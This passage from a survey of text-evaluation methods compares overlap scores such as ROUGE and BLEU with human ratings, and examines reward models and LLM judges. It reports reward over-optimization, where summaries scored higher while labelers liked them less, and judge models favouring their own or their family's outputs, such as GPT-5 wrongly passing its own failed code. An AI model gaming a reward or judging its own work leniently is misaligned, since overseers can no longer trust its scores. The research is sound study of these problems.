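Nearly all of the paraphrase's penalty comes from its wording, and very little from the extra fact. A summary that repeated the whole reference and inserted "until May" would have a ROUGE-1 recall of 1 and a precision of 10/12, for an F1 of 0.91. ROUGE recall alone wouldn't penalize the extra fact, but as *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) notes, it might not penalize a summary for being too long either. BERTScore would probably give the paraphrase credit for "shut" and "crossing", but not for "until May".

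Now suppose a different journalist had written the reference: "Engineers found cracks, so officials have shut the bridge until May." With both summaries unchanged, the paraphrase's ROUGE-1 F1 rises to 0.76 and the copied sentence's falls to 0.19.

### Training a model to raise its ROUGE score

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, accept that ROUGE ranks whole systems fairly well. This may be because researchers average it over hundreds of articles, which should cancel out accidents of wording. But developers were also using ROUGE as a training target, which requires it to pick out the best summary of a single article.

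One test used existing ratings by crowd workers of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 news articles. A summary counted as good if its average rating was at least 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, and was among the top two for its article. ROUGE-1 had a correlation of only 0.29 with the ratings. Of the summaries that ROUGE-2 scored as good, 41 percent were good by this definition, and it missed more than half of the good ones. BLEU and METEOR did about as badly.

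Böhm and colleagues then trained a reward model on the ratings. It takes the article and the summary as input, without a reference. On summaries held out from training, its scores had a correlation of 0.51 with the ratings. They used it to retrain a summarization system originally trained to raise its ROUGE score, and three people compared the two versions on 20 articles.

| Training target | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Average rating (1 to 3) | Articles on which it was rated higher |
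|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15% |
| Learned reward | 39.2 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75% |

Each version did better on the measure it was trained for. Twenty articles is a very small sample, though the difference in ratings was statistically significant. Repetition was part of the problem with the ROUGE-trained summaries, and six of them contained redundant sentences, compared with two of the others.

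Length may also have inflated ROUGE scores. In a second comparison, five people rated summaries of 30 articles from three systems that extract sentences without rewording them. The system with the highest ROUGE scores got the lowest average rating, 1.66 out of 3, and produced the longest summaries. Böhm and colleagues cite earlier research in which longer summaries got higher ROUGE scores, at least between 50 and 110 tokens.

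In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens as summaries are optimized more strongly for the score. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using the posters' own summaries as references. They also paid labelers to compare pairs of summaries, and trained reward models on those comparisons.

Their test used best-of-N sampling. A fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters writes N summaries of a post, a program scores them all, and the researchers keep the one with the highest score. A larger N means stronger optimization. The KL divergence between the selected summaries and the model's ordinary output is:

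KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

This gives 1.2 nats for N = 8 and 6.6 nats for N = 2,048, the largest N they tried. They ran the procedure with ROUGE and with three reward models, and had labelers compare the selected summaries with the references.

Choosing summaries by ROUGE improved quality at first, but the improvement peaked sooner than with any of the reward models, and at a substantially lower level. Quality then seemed to decline faster. ROUGE did worse even though it compares each summary with a human-written reference, which the reward models were not given. Past a certain point, extra overlap probably comes from matching the reference's incidental wording.

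Reward models can also fail when optimized too heavily. When Stiennon and colleagues used reinforcement learning to optimize heavily for an early reward model, the summaries eventually scored higher while labelers liked them less. Optimizing for ROUGE stopped improving summaries sooner, and they had improved less by then.

ROUGE also became less informative as the models improved. When both summaries came from fine-tuned models, labelers preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57 percent of the time. When both came from a model trained on human feedback, the figure was 50 percent, no better than chance. One likely reason is that closeness to a reference can't measure further progress once a model writes better summaries than the reference's author. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the references 61 percent of the time.

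The study also tested likelihood, the basis of perplexity. Labelers chose the summary with the higher log-probability under a fine-tuned model in 54 to 62 percent of pairs from fine-tuned models, but in only 47 or 48 percent of pairs from the model trained on feedback. Using a larger scoring model did not reliably improve agreement with labelers. Length probably explains part of the low agreement. In pairs from the model trained on feedback, labelers chose the longer summary 56 percent of the time, but it had the higher log-probability only 30 percent of the time.

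### The GPT-3 summaries that people preferred

The best-known case of ROUGE scores conflicting with readers' judgments involves GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2020. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) used a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and simply asked it to summarize each article in a given number of sentences. They compared it with BRIO, which was fine-tuned on the reference summaries of a particular dataset, and T0, which was trained on datasets for many tasks, including several for summarization.

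Goyal and colleagues collected 100 recent articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC, so that none of the models could have seen them in training. For each article, three crowd workers read all three summaries and chose the best and the worst, with ties allowed. The researchers deliberately did not define quality, and instead asked workers what they would like to see if they were browsing the web. The table shows majority votes, except in the last column, which comes from a separate test on older articles because the recent ones had no reference summaries.

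| Articles and system | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Named entities per 100 words | ROUGE-L, older articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN: GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 10.5 | 24.7 |
| CNN: BRIO | 36% | 24% | 12.9 | 31.4 |
| CNN: T0 | 8% | 67% | 12.8 | 28.5 |
| BBC: GPT-3 | 57% | 15% | 8.5 | 20.6 |
| BBC: T0 | 30% | 29% | 9.8 | 35.8 |
| BBC: BRIO | 20% | 56% | 9.1 | 41.0 |

Workers clearly preferred GPT-3's summaries for both outlets, but those summaries had the lowest ROUGE-L on both. They scored about 7 points below BRIO's on CNN articles and about 20 points below on BBC articles. Researchers had known that small differences in ROUGE meant little, but they generally trusted differences of 5 points or more. For the BBC, ROUGE-L ranked the three systems in the reverse of the workers' order.

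Individual workers often disagreed. All three unanimously chose GPT-3's summary for fewer than 30 percent of the articles. For more than 60 percent, at least one worker chose the runner-up's. The majority preference for GPT-3 is solid, but many readers liked the other style.

The human judgments and ROUGE scores covered different articles, so the two rankings might not be comparable. Jain, Keshava and colleagues (2023) removed most of this doubt in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Text Summarization with In-Context Learning*. They had three people rate the same systems' summaries of 100 of the older CNN articles from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. GPT-3 averaged 4.80, BRIO 4.65 and T0 4.27, while their ROUGE-L scores were 22.1, 28.2 and 26.6 respectively. GPT-3 again came first in the human ratings and last on overlap, but its lead over BRIO in the ratings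 was small.

Much of the gap comes from imitation, because BRIO and T0 had trained on reference summaries like the ones used for scoring, while GPT-3, as far as Goyal and colleagues knew, had not. T0 beat GPT-3 by between 4 and 15 ROUGE-L points on the three of the four datasets it had trained on, but on Newsroom, which it hadn't trained on, it scored 21.4 and GPT-3 scored 22.2.

### Fewer names, but a clearer account

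Judging by the named entities in the table (people, places, dates, percentages and so on), ROUGE did not reward bland text here. On CNN articles, GPT-3's summaries had 10.5 per 100 words and BRIO's had 12.9. ROUGE gave GPT-3's less specific summaries lower scores, although people preferred them.

Summaries of an article about American mortgages show the difference in style. BRIO's gave the average rate, 5.09 percent, and the week it applied to. GPT-3's had fewer figures but covered more of the story. It said only that rates had fallen slightly and were well above the previous year's, then explained that the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates to control inflation and would probably raise them again. Goyal and colleagues had the impression that GPT-3's summaries held about as much information as BRIO's and were easier to read, though somewhat wordier.

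The length of the summaries supports this impression. GPT-3's CNN summaries averaged about 68 words and BRIO's about 58, so a typical GPT-3 summary had roughly 7.1 named entities and a typical BRIO summary 7.5. GPT-3's one-sentence BBC summaries were longer than the others and contained slightly more named entities in total, despite having fewer per 100 words. GPT-3's text was less dense, but it didn't leave out many more details. Workers also didn't simply choose the longer summary, since the correlation between the difference in length and the difference in votes was 0.17 for CNN and 0.02 for the BBC.

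The study doesn't establish why people preferred GPT-3. Workers who disliked BRIO's BBC summaries often mentioned false or misleading statements, and those who disliked T0's CNN summaries complained of irrelevant details and missing key points. A preference for familiar wording, which has been found in preference data, may also have helped GPT-3. Overlap with the reference did not favour bland summaries here, because the CNN references are bullet points from a news site, full of names and figures, and BRIO had learned to write like them. Overlap with vague references would have favoured vague summaries.

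### References that readers dislike

Overlap with a reference is only worth measuring if the reference is good. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had people rate the references along with summaries from ten large models and two fine-tuned ones, BRIO and Pegasus. They used 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail, where the references are the bullet points, and 100 BBC articles from XSum, where each reference is one sentence. Three workers judged whether each summary was faithful to the article and rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5.

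| Summaries | XSum faithfulness | XSum relevance | CNN/DailyMail faithfulness | CNN/DailyMail relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing references | 0.37 | 3.00 | 0.84 | 3.94 |
| BRIO | 0.58 | 3.89 | 0.94 | 4.40 |
| Instruct Davinci, no examples | 0.97 | 4.28 | 0.99 | 4.60 |

Instruct Davinci is a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Nearly two thirds of the XSum references were unfaithful, largely because the dataset's builders used each article's opening sentence as the reference and removed it from the article. That sentence often contains facts that appear nowhere else in the article, so it may be true but unsupported by the remaining text.

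However, a program that sees only the remaining text has to make things up to imitate such references. When Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues put five of these references in Instruct Davinci's prompt as examples, the faithfulness of its summaries fell from 0.97 to 0.77.

The team used Kendall's tau to measure how well ROUGE-L ranked the systems. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On CNN/DailyMail, tau between ROUGE-L and rated relevance was 0.72, so the two agreed on about 86 percent of pairs. On XSum, tau between ROUGE-L and faithfulness was −0.27, so they agreed on only about 37 percent, and the system with the higher ROUGE-L score was usually the less faithful one. BERTScore did about as badly, with a tau of −0.23, because it compares outputs with the same faulty references.

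XSum's references were much better in one respect, coherence, where they were rated 4.13, and ROUGE-L's tau with coherence was 0.71. Overlap scores thus worked best for the qualities in which the references were strong. They also worked better among similar systems. On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L wrongly ranked the fine-tuned models above the large ones. But when Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues compared only the large models, people usually preferred the higher-scoring one if the scores differed by more than 5 points.

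Stiennon and colleagues' labelers rated even CNN/DailyMail's reference summaries below the first three sentences of the article, with averages of 5.54 and 6.23 out of 7. Length explained most of the gap, but the opening sentences still scored slightly higher after the researchers adjusted for it. The researchers then read the 20 cases, out of 143, in which labelers had preferred the opening sentences by 3 points or more. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, often because the references are written as bullet points that assume the reader has seen the headline. In 10 the reference included information that wasn't in the article.

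To find out whether better references would help, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues hired six freelance writers to summarize 50 articles from each dataset in about 50 words. Across both datasets, workers rated the new summaries 0.93 for faithfulness and the old references 0.64. With the freelancers' summaries as references, ROUGE-L's correlation with faithfulness on XSum changed from negative to clearly positive, though the paper shows this in a graph and gives no coefficient. The researchers retested only this score and this quality, so the result doesn't show that good references would make overlap scores reliable in general.

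A deeper difficulty is that a reference shows what one person wrote, which may not be what that person would choose to read. The freelancers reworded the articles heavily, and the stretches they copied averaged about 2 words, against 12 for Instruct Davinci. Readers liked the two groups of summaries equally overall, and found the freelancers' more informative only 51.1 percent of the time, so heavier rewording didn't seem to include more facts. Individual readers had strong and differing tastes, and one freelancer who reworded heavily when writing preferred Instruct Davinci's summaries 57 percent of the time.

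### Summaries by newer models

Doubts about ROUGE are much older than GPT-3. According to *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), Liu and Liu reported in 2008 that it correlated poorly with human ratings of meeting summaries. Much of the argument against ROUGE still relies on the GPT-3 result, which *LLM-ReSum* (2026) cites as an example of how far automatic scores can diverge from readers' judgments.

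Casola and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, and small Llama and Qwen models, which are all old now but write far better than BRIO or T0. Each model summarized 48 documents from 12 genres, and each document already had five human summaries. Three computational linguistics students rated all the summaries without knowing who or what had written them. They rated the human summaries slightly lower than Claude's for coherence, fluency and relevance, and the same for factual consistency.

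BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR, BERTScore and BLEURT (a score trained on human judgments) all correlated weakly or not at all with the ratings of individual summaries by these models. The correlations were higher for an older set of summaries by 16 systems built between 2017 and 2019. More references improved the results for the older systems but not for the new ones.

A narrow range of quality probably explains part of this. Every model averaged between 4.1 and 4.8 out of 5 on each of the four criteria, so there was little difference for a score to detect, and ratings from a few students are noisy. The scores might still distinguish a good model from a terrible one, but researchers who compare current models, or check whether an intervention has slightly damaged one, are working within that narrow range.

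Casola and colleagues also scored human-written summaries against one another. If overlap measured quality, careful human summaries should score well. On CNN/DailyMail news articles, the human summaries averaged a ROUGE-L of 28.5 out of 100. BRIO, a model trained to imitate the reference summaries, scored 31.4 on CNN articles in Goyal and colleagues' test. The comparison is rough because the articles and the number of references differ, but people apparently have no advantage over BRIO on this measure.

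ROUGE-1 also varied by about 35 points on average between the highest- and lowest-scoring human summaries of the same article, while the outputs of all the models varied by less than 20. The choice of reference can therefore matter more than the choice of model. To measure the effect on rankings, the team picked one human reference per article at random, ranked the models, and repeated this 100 times. With BLEU and ROUGE, the rankings agreed only weakly or moderately, and some pairs of rankings were negatively correlated. On the news articles, the usual version of ROUGE needed 5 to 10 references to become as stable as BERTScore was with one.

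METEOR and BLEURT gave more stable rankings, even with a single reference. But stable rankings are not necessarily accurate, since a score can put models in the same wrong order every time.

### Stock phrases in translation

Translation is a cleaner test of what references reward, because the source text fixes what the output should say. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, argue that standard references share a bias. Translators often keep close to the word order and sentence structure of the original, which produces what researchers call translationese, text that is more monotonous than natural writing. BLEU then favours programs that translate in the same way.

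To fix this, they had linguists paraphrase the German references for an English-to-German test of 1,997 sentences. The first paraphrases changed little, so they told the linguists to reword each sentence as much as possible, using synonyms and a different structure, without changing the meaning. They then scored three systems against the old and new references. One was trained only on paired English and German sentences. The other two also used extra German text, which tends to make the output sound more natural.

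| System | Human rating (0 to 100) | BLEU, standard reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired sentences only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With automatic post-editing | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

Scoring against the standard reference ranked the worst system first. Scoring against the paraphrased one ranked all three correctly, though by margins of only 0.2 points. The pattern was similar among the seven best entries in a 2019 translation contest. Human raters scored Facebook's entry highest, but among the seven, BLEU ranked it sixth with the standard reference and first with the paraphrased one. Across all 22 entries, tau rose only from 0.72 to 0.79, because almost any score can separate the best systems from the worst.

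Raters scored the paraphrased references slightly lower for accuracy than the originals, 81.8 against 85.3 out of 100. Freitag and colleagues suspect this is because unusual sentence structures are harder to check against the source. Even so, using the paraphrased references gave a better ranking of systems.

Switching from the standard reference to the paraphrased one made the same formula reward details instead of stock phrases in the same translations. With the standard reference, the four-token sequence that Facebook's output matched most often was the German for "he said" with a comma before it and a full stop after it, which matched 28 times. With the paraphrased reference, the most frequent matches were "Wheeling, West Virginia", "from Christine Blasey Ford" and "7.5 magnitude earthquake", at three times each. A linguist can reword "he said" but has to keep names and measurements,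 so the matches that survive paraphrasing tend to be specific. These particular phrases matched too rarely to have contributed much to the total.

Other evidence suggests that paraphrasing has limits. *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (2020) found that adding machine-made paraphrases to the references moderately improved BLEU's agreement with human judgments. Human paraphrases helped most, but even those gains were relatively small. Freitag and colleagues' method replaces the standard references with paraphrases. They found that adding paraphrases to the standard references instead hardly helped, because BLEU accepts a match with any reference and the standard ones still supplied most of the matches.

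Paraphrased references would probably help less with summaries than with translations. A translator has to convey everything in the source, so good translations differ mainly in wording, while good summaries can also differ in which facts they include. If the journalist left out the date the bridge reopens, rewording the reference won't add it, and a summary that includes the date will still get no credit for it.

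## Whether a capable model as judge removes the bias

An LLM judge needs no reference text, so it can give a summary credit for a date that the journalist left out. But the judge is also a language model, and if it rates text higher for being predictable, replacing perplexity with a judge keeps the same bias and makes it harder to notice.

### Ratings that follow perplexity

The first evidence of this comes from judges that are old by 2026 standards. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 rate news summaries from SummEval, a dataset in which experts had rated 16 systems' summaries of 100 articles. They computed each summary's perplexity with a version of GPT-3, then averaged it over the summaries that got the same rating.

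| Rating | Coherence, GPT-4 | Coherence, experts | Relevance, GPT-4 | Relevance, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 7.53 | 7.14 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 7.33 | 6.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 6.44 | 6.42 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 5.51 | 6.26 |

Summaries that GPT-4 rated 2 for coherence had an average perplexity 53 percent higher than those it rated 5. For the experts' ratings, the difference was 7 percent.

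A correlation like this doesn't show bias on its own, because predictable text may also be better. The comparison therefore needs the experts' ratings, though they are an imperfect check. GPT-4 gave lower ratings than the experts did, at least for factual consistency, so its top ratings may have gone to a smaller and more select group of summaries.

The source articles provide a cleaner test. GPT-4's ratings also followed the perplexity of the article being summarized, which averaged 8.32 for summaries it rated 2 for coherence and 6.51 for those it rated 5. The experts' ratings don't show this pattern (7.67 and 7.63), but they should if the cause were that predictable articles are easier to summarize well.

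Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared model judges with people at matched levels of perplexity, using 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' responses. GPT-4 favoured its own responses. It agreed with people 94.5 percent of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5 percent when they preferred the other model's.

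To find out why judges favour their own responses, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of responses by the difference in their perplexity under the judge. Within each group, they compared how often the judge and people picked the first response. They tested six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters this way. Four leaned towards the more predictable response more strongly than people did, as did Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in a separate test. When perplexity was matched, whether the judge had written the response itself made little difference for most of the six. The team concludes that self-preference may really be a preference for familiar text. They couldn't test this on GPT-4, the model with the strongest self-preference, because OpenAI didn't provide the necessary probabilities.

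Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, turned the same idea into a single number:

BiasScore = ρ( log p(output | input), judge's score − human score )

Here ρ is the rank correlation across all outputs, after putting the two sets of scores on the same scale. It is zero if the judge's disagreements with people have nothing to do with likelihood, and positive if the judge overrates likely text and underrates unlikely text. On sentences that programs had generated from structured data, the score was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama2-13B. On grammar corrections it was 0.43 and 0.21. (GPT-3.5's figures rely on Llama's probabilities.)

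With the generated sentences, GPT-3.5's bias was weakest for fluency, at 0.26, and strongest for relevance, at 0.43. This is a problem for detecting bland text, which should lose marks for its content rather than its fluency.

Ohi and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias. Their prompts had included eight randomly chosen rated examples. They replaced these with the eight training examples on which the judge had been most biased, each with its human score. On the generated sentences, Llama's bias fell from 0.17 to 0.02, but GPT-3.5's fell only from 0.38 to 0.32. GPT-3.5's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.48 to 0.58, so the method was worth using even though most of the bias remained. On grammar corrections, the overall improvements were small and not statistically significant.

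Comparing the judge with human raters doesn't completely remove the confound. If human ratings are noisy, they follow real quality less closely, and a judge that follows it well could look biased towards predictable text. The comparison could also understate the bias, because human raters seem to prefer familiar wording too, and it measures only how much stronger the judge's preference is.

When Stureborg and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate four qualities of a summary in a single response, its scores for coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for people's scores. A fluent but empty summary could therefore get a high score for content simply because GPT-4 rated its fluency first. Asking about one quality at a time avoids this.

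### Judges and their own families

Another way to deal with the confound is to compare different judges on the same text, so that its quality is the same for all of them. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared the responses from every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge rated its own output.

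Awuni and colleagues measured favouritism by comparing how often a model family's responses won with its own judge and with the other three judges, counting ties as half. Qwen's responses won 62.0 percent of comparisons with the Qwen judge and 54.4 percent with the others. Yi's won 49.7 percent with the Yi judge and 42.1 percent with the others. Qwen and Yi therefore had the same bias, 7.6 points, while Gemma's was 8.4 points and Llama's 3.4. A simpler measure is how much more a judge supports its own family's responses than the others'. By that measure, the Qwen judge favours Qwen by 16 points and the Yi judge shows no such preference for Yi, but the difference mostly reflects quality, because Qwen's responses were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest.

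Responses from a judge's own family were also much easier for it to predict. Their average log-probability per token was −0.69, against −1.38 for other families' responses, which corresponds to perplexities of about 2 and 4. In a regression that controlled for measured quality and length, being from the same family raised the odds of a judge's support by 35 percent. Adding likelihood to the regression reduced this increase to 12 percent and the coefficient by 61 percent, from 0.299 to 0.116.

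Awuni and colleagues say their result does not show that familiarity causes 61 percent of the favouritism. In this type of regression, adding a variable can change the other coefficients even if that variable isn't the cause. Familiarity and favouritism could also share a cause, since models trained in similar ways may both write in a certain style and have learned to rate that style highly. To check whether quality explained the favouritism, the team had two researchers label pairs without knowing which models had written them. Adding those labels hardly changed the same-family coefficient (0.370 before, 0.382 after). However, the researchers agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs, so they could have missed smaller differences in quality.

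Swapping the order of two responses also changed these judges' choice of winner in 55.4 percent of cases. A judge with a noisy preference, which picked its favourite with probability p each time, would reverse itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which can't exceed one half. Gemma's rate was 78.8 percent, so it must often have been choosing by position. The study counts reversed pairs as ties, which probably reduces the measured favouritism.

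When a program can check the answer, there is no need to estimate quality. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge whether outputs met specific criteria, such as containing no commas or passing a given programming test. They measured how often a judge said an output met a criterion that it had failed. On programming tests, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38.0 percent of its own failures, but only 1.9 percent of failures by unrelated models.

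They then tested whether perplexity explained such results by comparing each judge's own outputs with others in the same quarter of the perplexity range. They could do this only for the nine open models, and only the lowest quarter contained enough of the judges' own outputs to be informative. In that quarter, on programming tests, judges were 1.48 times as likely to pass their own failed outputs as those of other models (95 percent interval 1.10 to 2.61). A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and the ratio was 1.03 for answers to medical questions and 0.94 for following instructions.

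Self-preference therefore clearly remained after matching on perplexity in one of the three tests, which involved code. Matching within a quarter of the range is also coarse, because a judge's own outputs may still be the most predictable ones in that quarter. Whether the judge could recognize its own work seemed to matter more. On the programming tests, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that a judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't.

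*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that perplexity also only partly explained judges' preferences between languages. Judges saw a correct and an incorrect answer to each exam question, one in English and one in another language, and most tended to favour English. For one judge that the team examined closely, the correlation between its preferences and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4. At the same difference in log perplexity, that judge was still more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

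### Following two judges through training

Post-training tends to make a model's writing more predictable. If it also makes the model score predictable writing higher, a post-trained judge would reward the change that researchers want it to detect. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested for this effect in two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training.

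Each copy wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The raw model from the other family scored them, with the prompt included so that short stories weren't penalized for lacking context. Each copy also judged 200 pairs of the other family's stories. The researchers measured the probability that the judge would pick each story as "better", averaged over both orders of the pair, and used a regression to estimate how this probability changed with the story's surprisal, holding length fixed.

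The table's third column gives the rise in that probability when a story becomes one nat per token more predictable, so a positive number means the judge favors predictable stories. The last two columns come from a basic competence check, in which the judge chose between a story and the same words in random order.

| Copy of the model | Surprisal of its stories | Taste for predictable stories | Chose the real story as "better" | Chose the real story as "more creative" |
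|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, raw | 1.915 nats | 0.057 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2, fine-tuned on examples | −9.2% | 0.048 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2, trained on preferences | −7.0% | 0.064 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2, final | −7.7% | 0.069 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr, raw | 2.105 nats | −0.024 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr, fine-tuned on examples | −24.9% | −0.023 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr, trained on preferences (final) | −24.0% | −0.076 | 98% | 40% |

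Fine-tuning made the writing much more predictable but hardly changed the judges' preference for predictable stories. For Zephyr, the fall in surprisal corresponds to a drop in perplexity from 8.2 to 4.9. Two stories in a pair typically differed in surprisal by 0.3 to 0.45 nats per token, so the largest estimated increase in a judge's preference for the more predictable story would raise its probability of choosing that story by less than one percentage point.

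With only ten prompts, the estimates are uncertain. Nik Khah and Bahreini put the 95 percent upper bound on how much training increased the lean towards predictable stories at 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. OLMo-2's raw model already leaned that way by about 2.6 points, so the data can't rule out that training doubled the lean. The researchers also warn that resampling from so few prompts can make a bound look tighter than it is.

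The result concerns only what post-training adds. A judge could already have developed a bias toward predictable text during pretraining. The tests also used only small models from 2023 and 2024, and no judge rated stories written by models from its own family.

The word "creative" caused a more obvious problem. When asked which text was more creative, both raw models could distinguish a story from scrambled words, but every trained copy failed. Most tended to pick whichever text came first. The fine-tuned Zephyr model chose the scrambled text 87 percent of the time, perhaps because it treated "creative" as "unusual". A researcher who asked this judge for the more creative of two outputs would have rewarded broken text, which perplexity penalises. Training also made the judges favour longer stories when asked about creativity.

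The main experiment couldn't separate predictability from quality, because the two stories in a pair always came from different stages of training. A judge that preferred the later model's story might have liked its predictability or anything else that training had improved. The researchers therefore tried to produce pairs from a single model that differed in predictability but were equally good. They tried three methods:

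- They asked the final Zephyr model for a response that it would give with a probability below 10 percent. The stories were no less predictable than usual.
- They raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3. This increased surprisal by 0.77 nats per token but damaged some of the stories. In one, a map shows a river that "hasn't existed for centuries", and the narrator then asks how it can be missing from the map.
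- They picked pairs of ordinary stories that happened to differ in surprisal. The gap was much smaller, 0.18 nats, and two of the four less predictable stories that the researchers read had serious breaks in logic.

The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. So few ratings, all by the researchers themselves, prove little, but they stopped the experiment because a judge that made the same choices might have been right. None of these stories was repetitive. The small model's less predictable writing was often incoherent, so the experiment needs a stronger model to write the stories, or human stories that people have already rated.

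### When the writer knows more than the judge

A weak scoring model gives a low score to a correct fact it hasn't learned. A judge can make a similar mistake, because it may have to grade answers to questions it can't answer itself. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found that a judge can agree well with human graders overall and still grade poorly on the questions it couldn't answer. An average over many questions hides this because most of the questions are easy.

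One remedy is to give the judge a correct answer written by a person. With good reference answers, a small judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, agreed with human graders more than GPT-4o did with reference answers written by a model. Checking an answer against a correct one is easier than knowing the correct answer, so even a weak judge can do it.

Giving the judge a reference works best for questions with one right answer. For summaries and stories, a judge that relies on a reference for its facts would have some of the same problems as overlap scores.

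A model judge can differ widely from human experts on specialist subjects. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Polish model on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The models scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examining committee expected more than 90 percent. When another language model graded the exam, its marks differed substantially from the committee's. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of these and should do better on the same exam, but the problem would return wherever judging a text requires knowledge the judge lacks.

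A stronger model's mistakes are also harder to catch. In the programming tests used by Pombal and colleagues, 65 percent of GPT-5's failures were in programs that the 12 judges assessed with less than 70 percent accuracy on average, compared with 19 percent for the much weaker Gemma-4B. The judges' accuracy ranged from 46 percent (Gemma-4B) to 97 percent (GPT-5).

None of these studies directly tests whether a judge model favors bland text when it lacks information about the subject, but this seems likely in some cases. Suppose one biography says that a woman moved to Tromsø in 1987 and another says that she moved abroad when she was young. A judge without information about her life can't confirm the city or the year. If its instructions are to penalize unsupported claims, the vague version is less likely to lose points because it contains fewer details to check. Giving the judge the source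 material would remove much of the specific version's disadvantage, just as context helps a scoring model.

### Judges of creative writing

A bias toward predictable text should do the most harm in fiction. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 short stories by people and 100 by five language models. Human readers and an LLM judge rated each story from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without being told who had written it.

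| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

Readers' ratings of the two groups differed significantly only on authenticity and elaboration, both in favour of the AI stories. The judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities. It gave every AI story full marks for six of them, including originality and creativity, so its scores for those six can't be used to rank one model's stories above another's.

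The judge's scores varied more on the human stories, but their agreement with readers' scores was still weak. Kendall's tau was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, so the judge's surprise ratings were essentially unrelated to those of readers.

The team also computed each story's perplexity under the judge itself. The judge gave less predictable stories lower scores on all 11 qualities, with moderate correlations for originality and novelty, although one would expect less predictable stories to seem more novel, if anything. If the AI stories were also more predictable, a general preference for AI writing would produce the same correlations, even if predictability didn't cause that preference. Readers' ratings also fell slightly as perplexity rose (the strongest correlation was −0.23), so some of the pattern may reflect real differences in quality.

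*WritingPreferenceBench* removes some of these differences in advance. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), its pairs of texts are free of grammatical and factual errors and similar in length, and 11 professional evaluators scored each text for creativity, style and emotional resonance. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, 14 LLM judges agreed with the evaluators' preferences on an average of only 53.9 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best judge reached 68.7 percent on the English pairs. Reward models averaged 58.2 percent, and the best reached 81.8 percent in English, so the evaluators' choices were not random, but general-purpose judges predicted them badly when the texts had no obvious faults.

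Results for advertising ideas were similar. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), judges' rankings of models typically correlated with human panels' rankings at 0.35 or lower, and switching judges often changed the order.

*LitBench* (2025) is more favourable to judges. It found that the strongest general-purpose judges came close to models trained to evaluate creative writing. However, it measures good writing by a story's Reddit upvotes, which reflect what a large group of readers enjoyed rather than what professional writers would choose.

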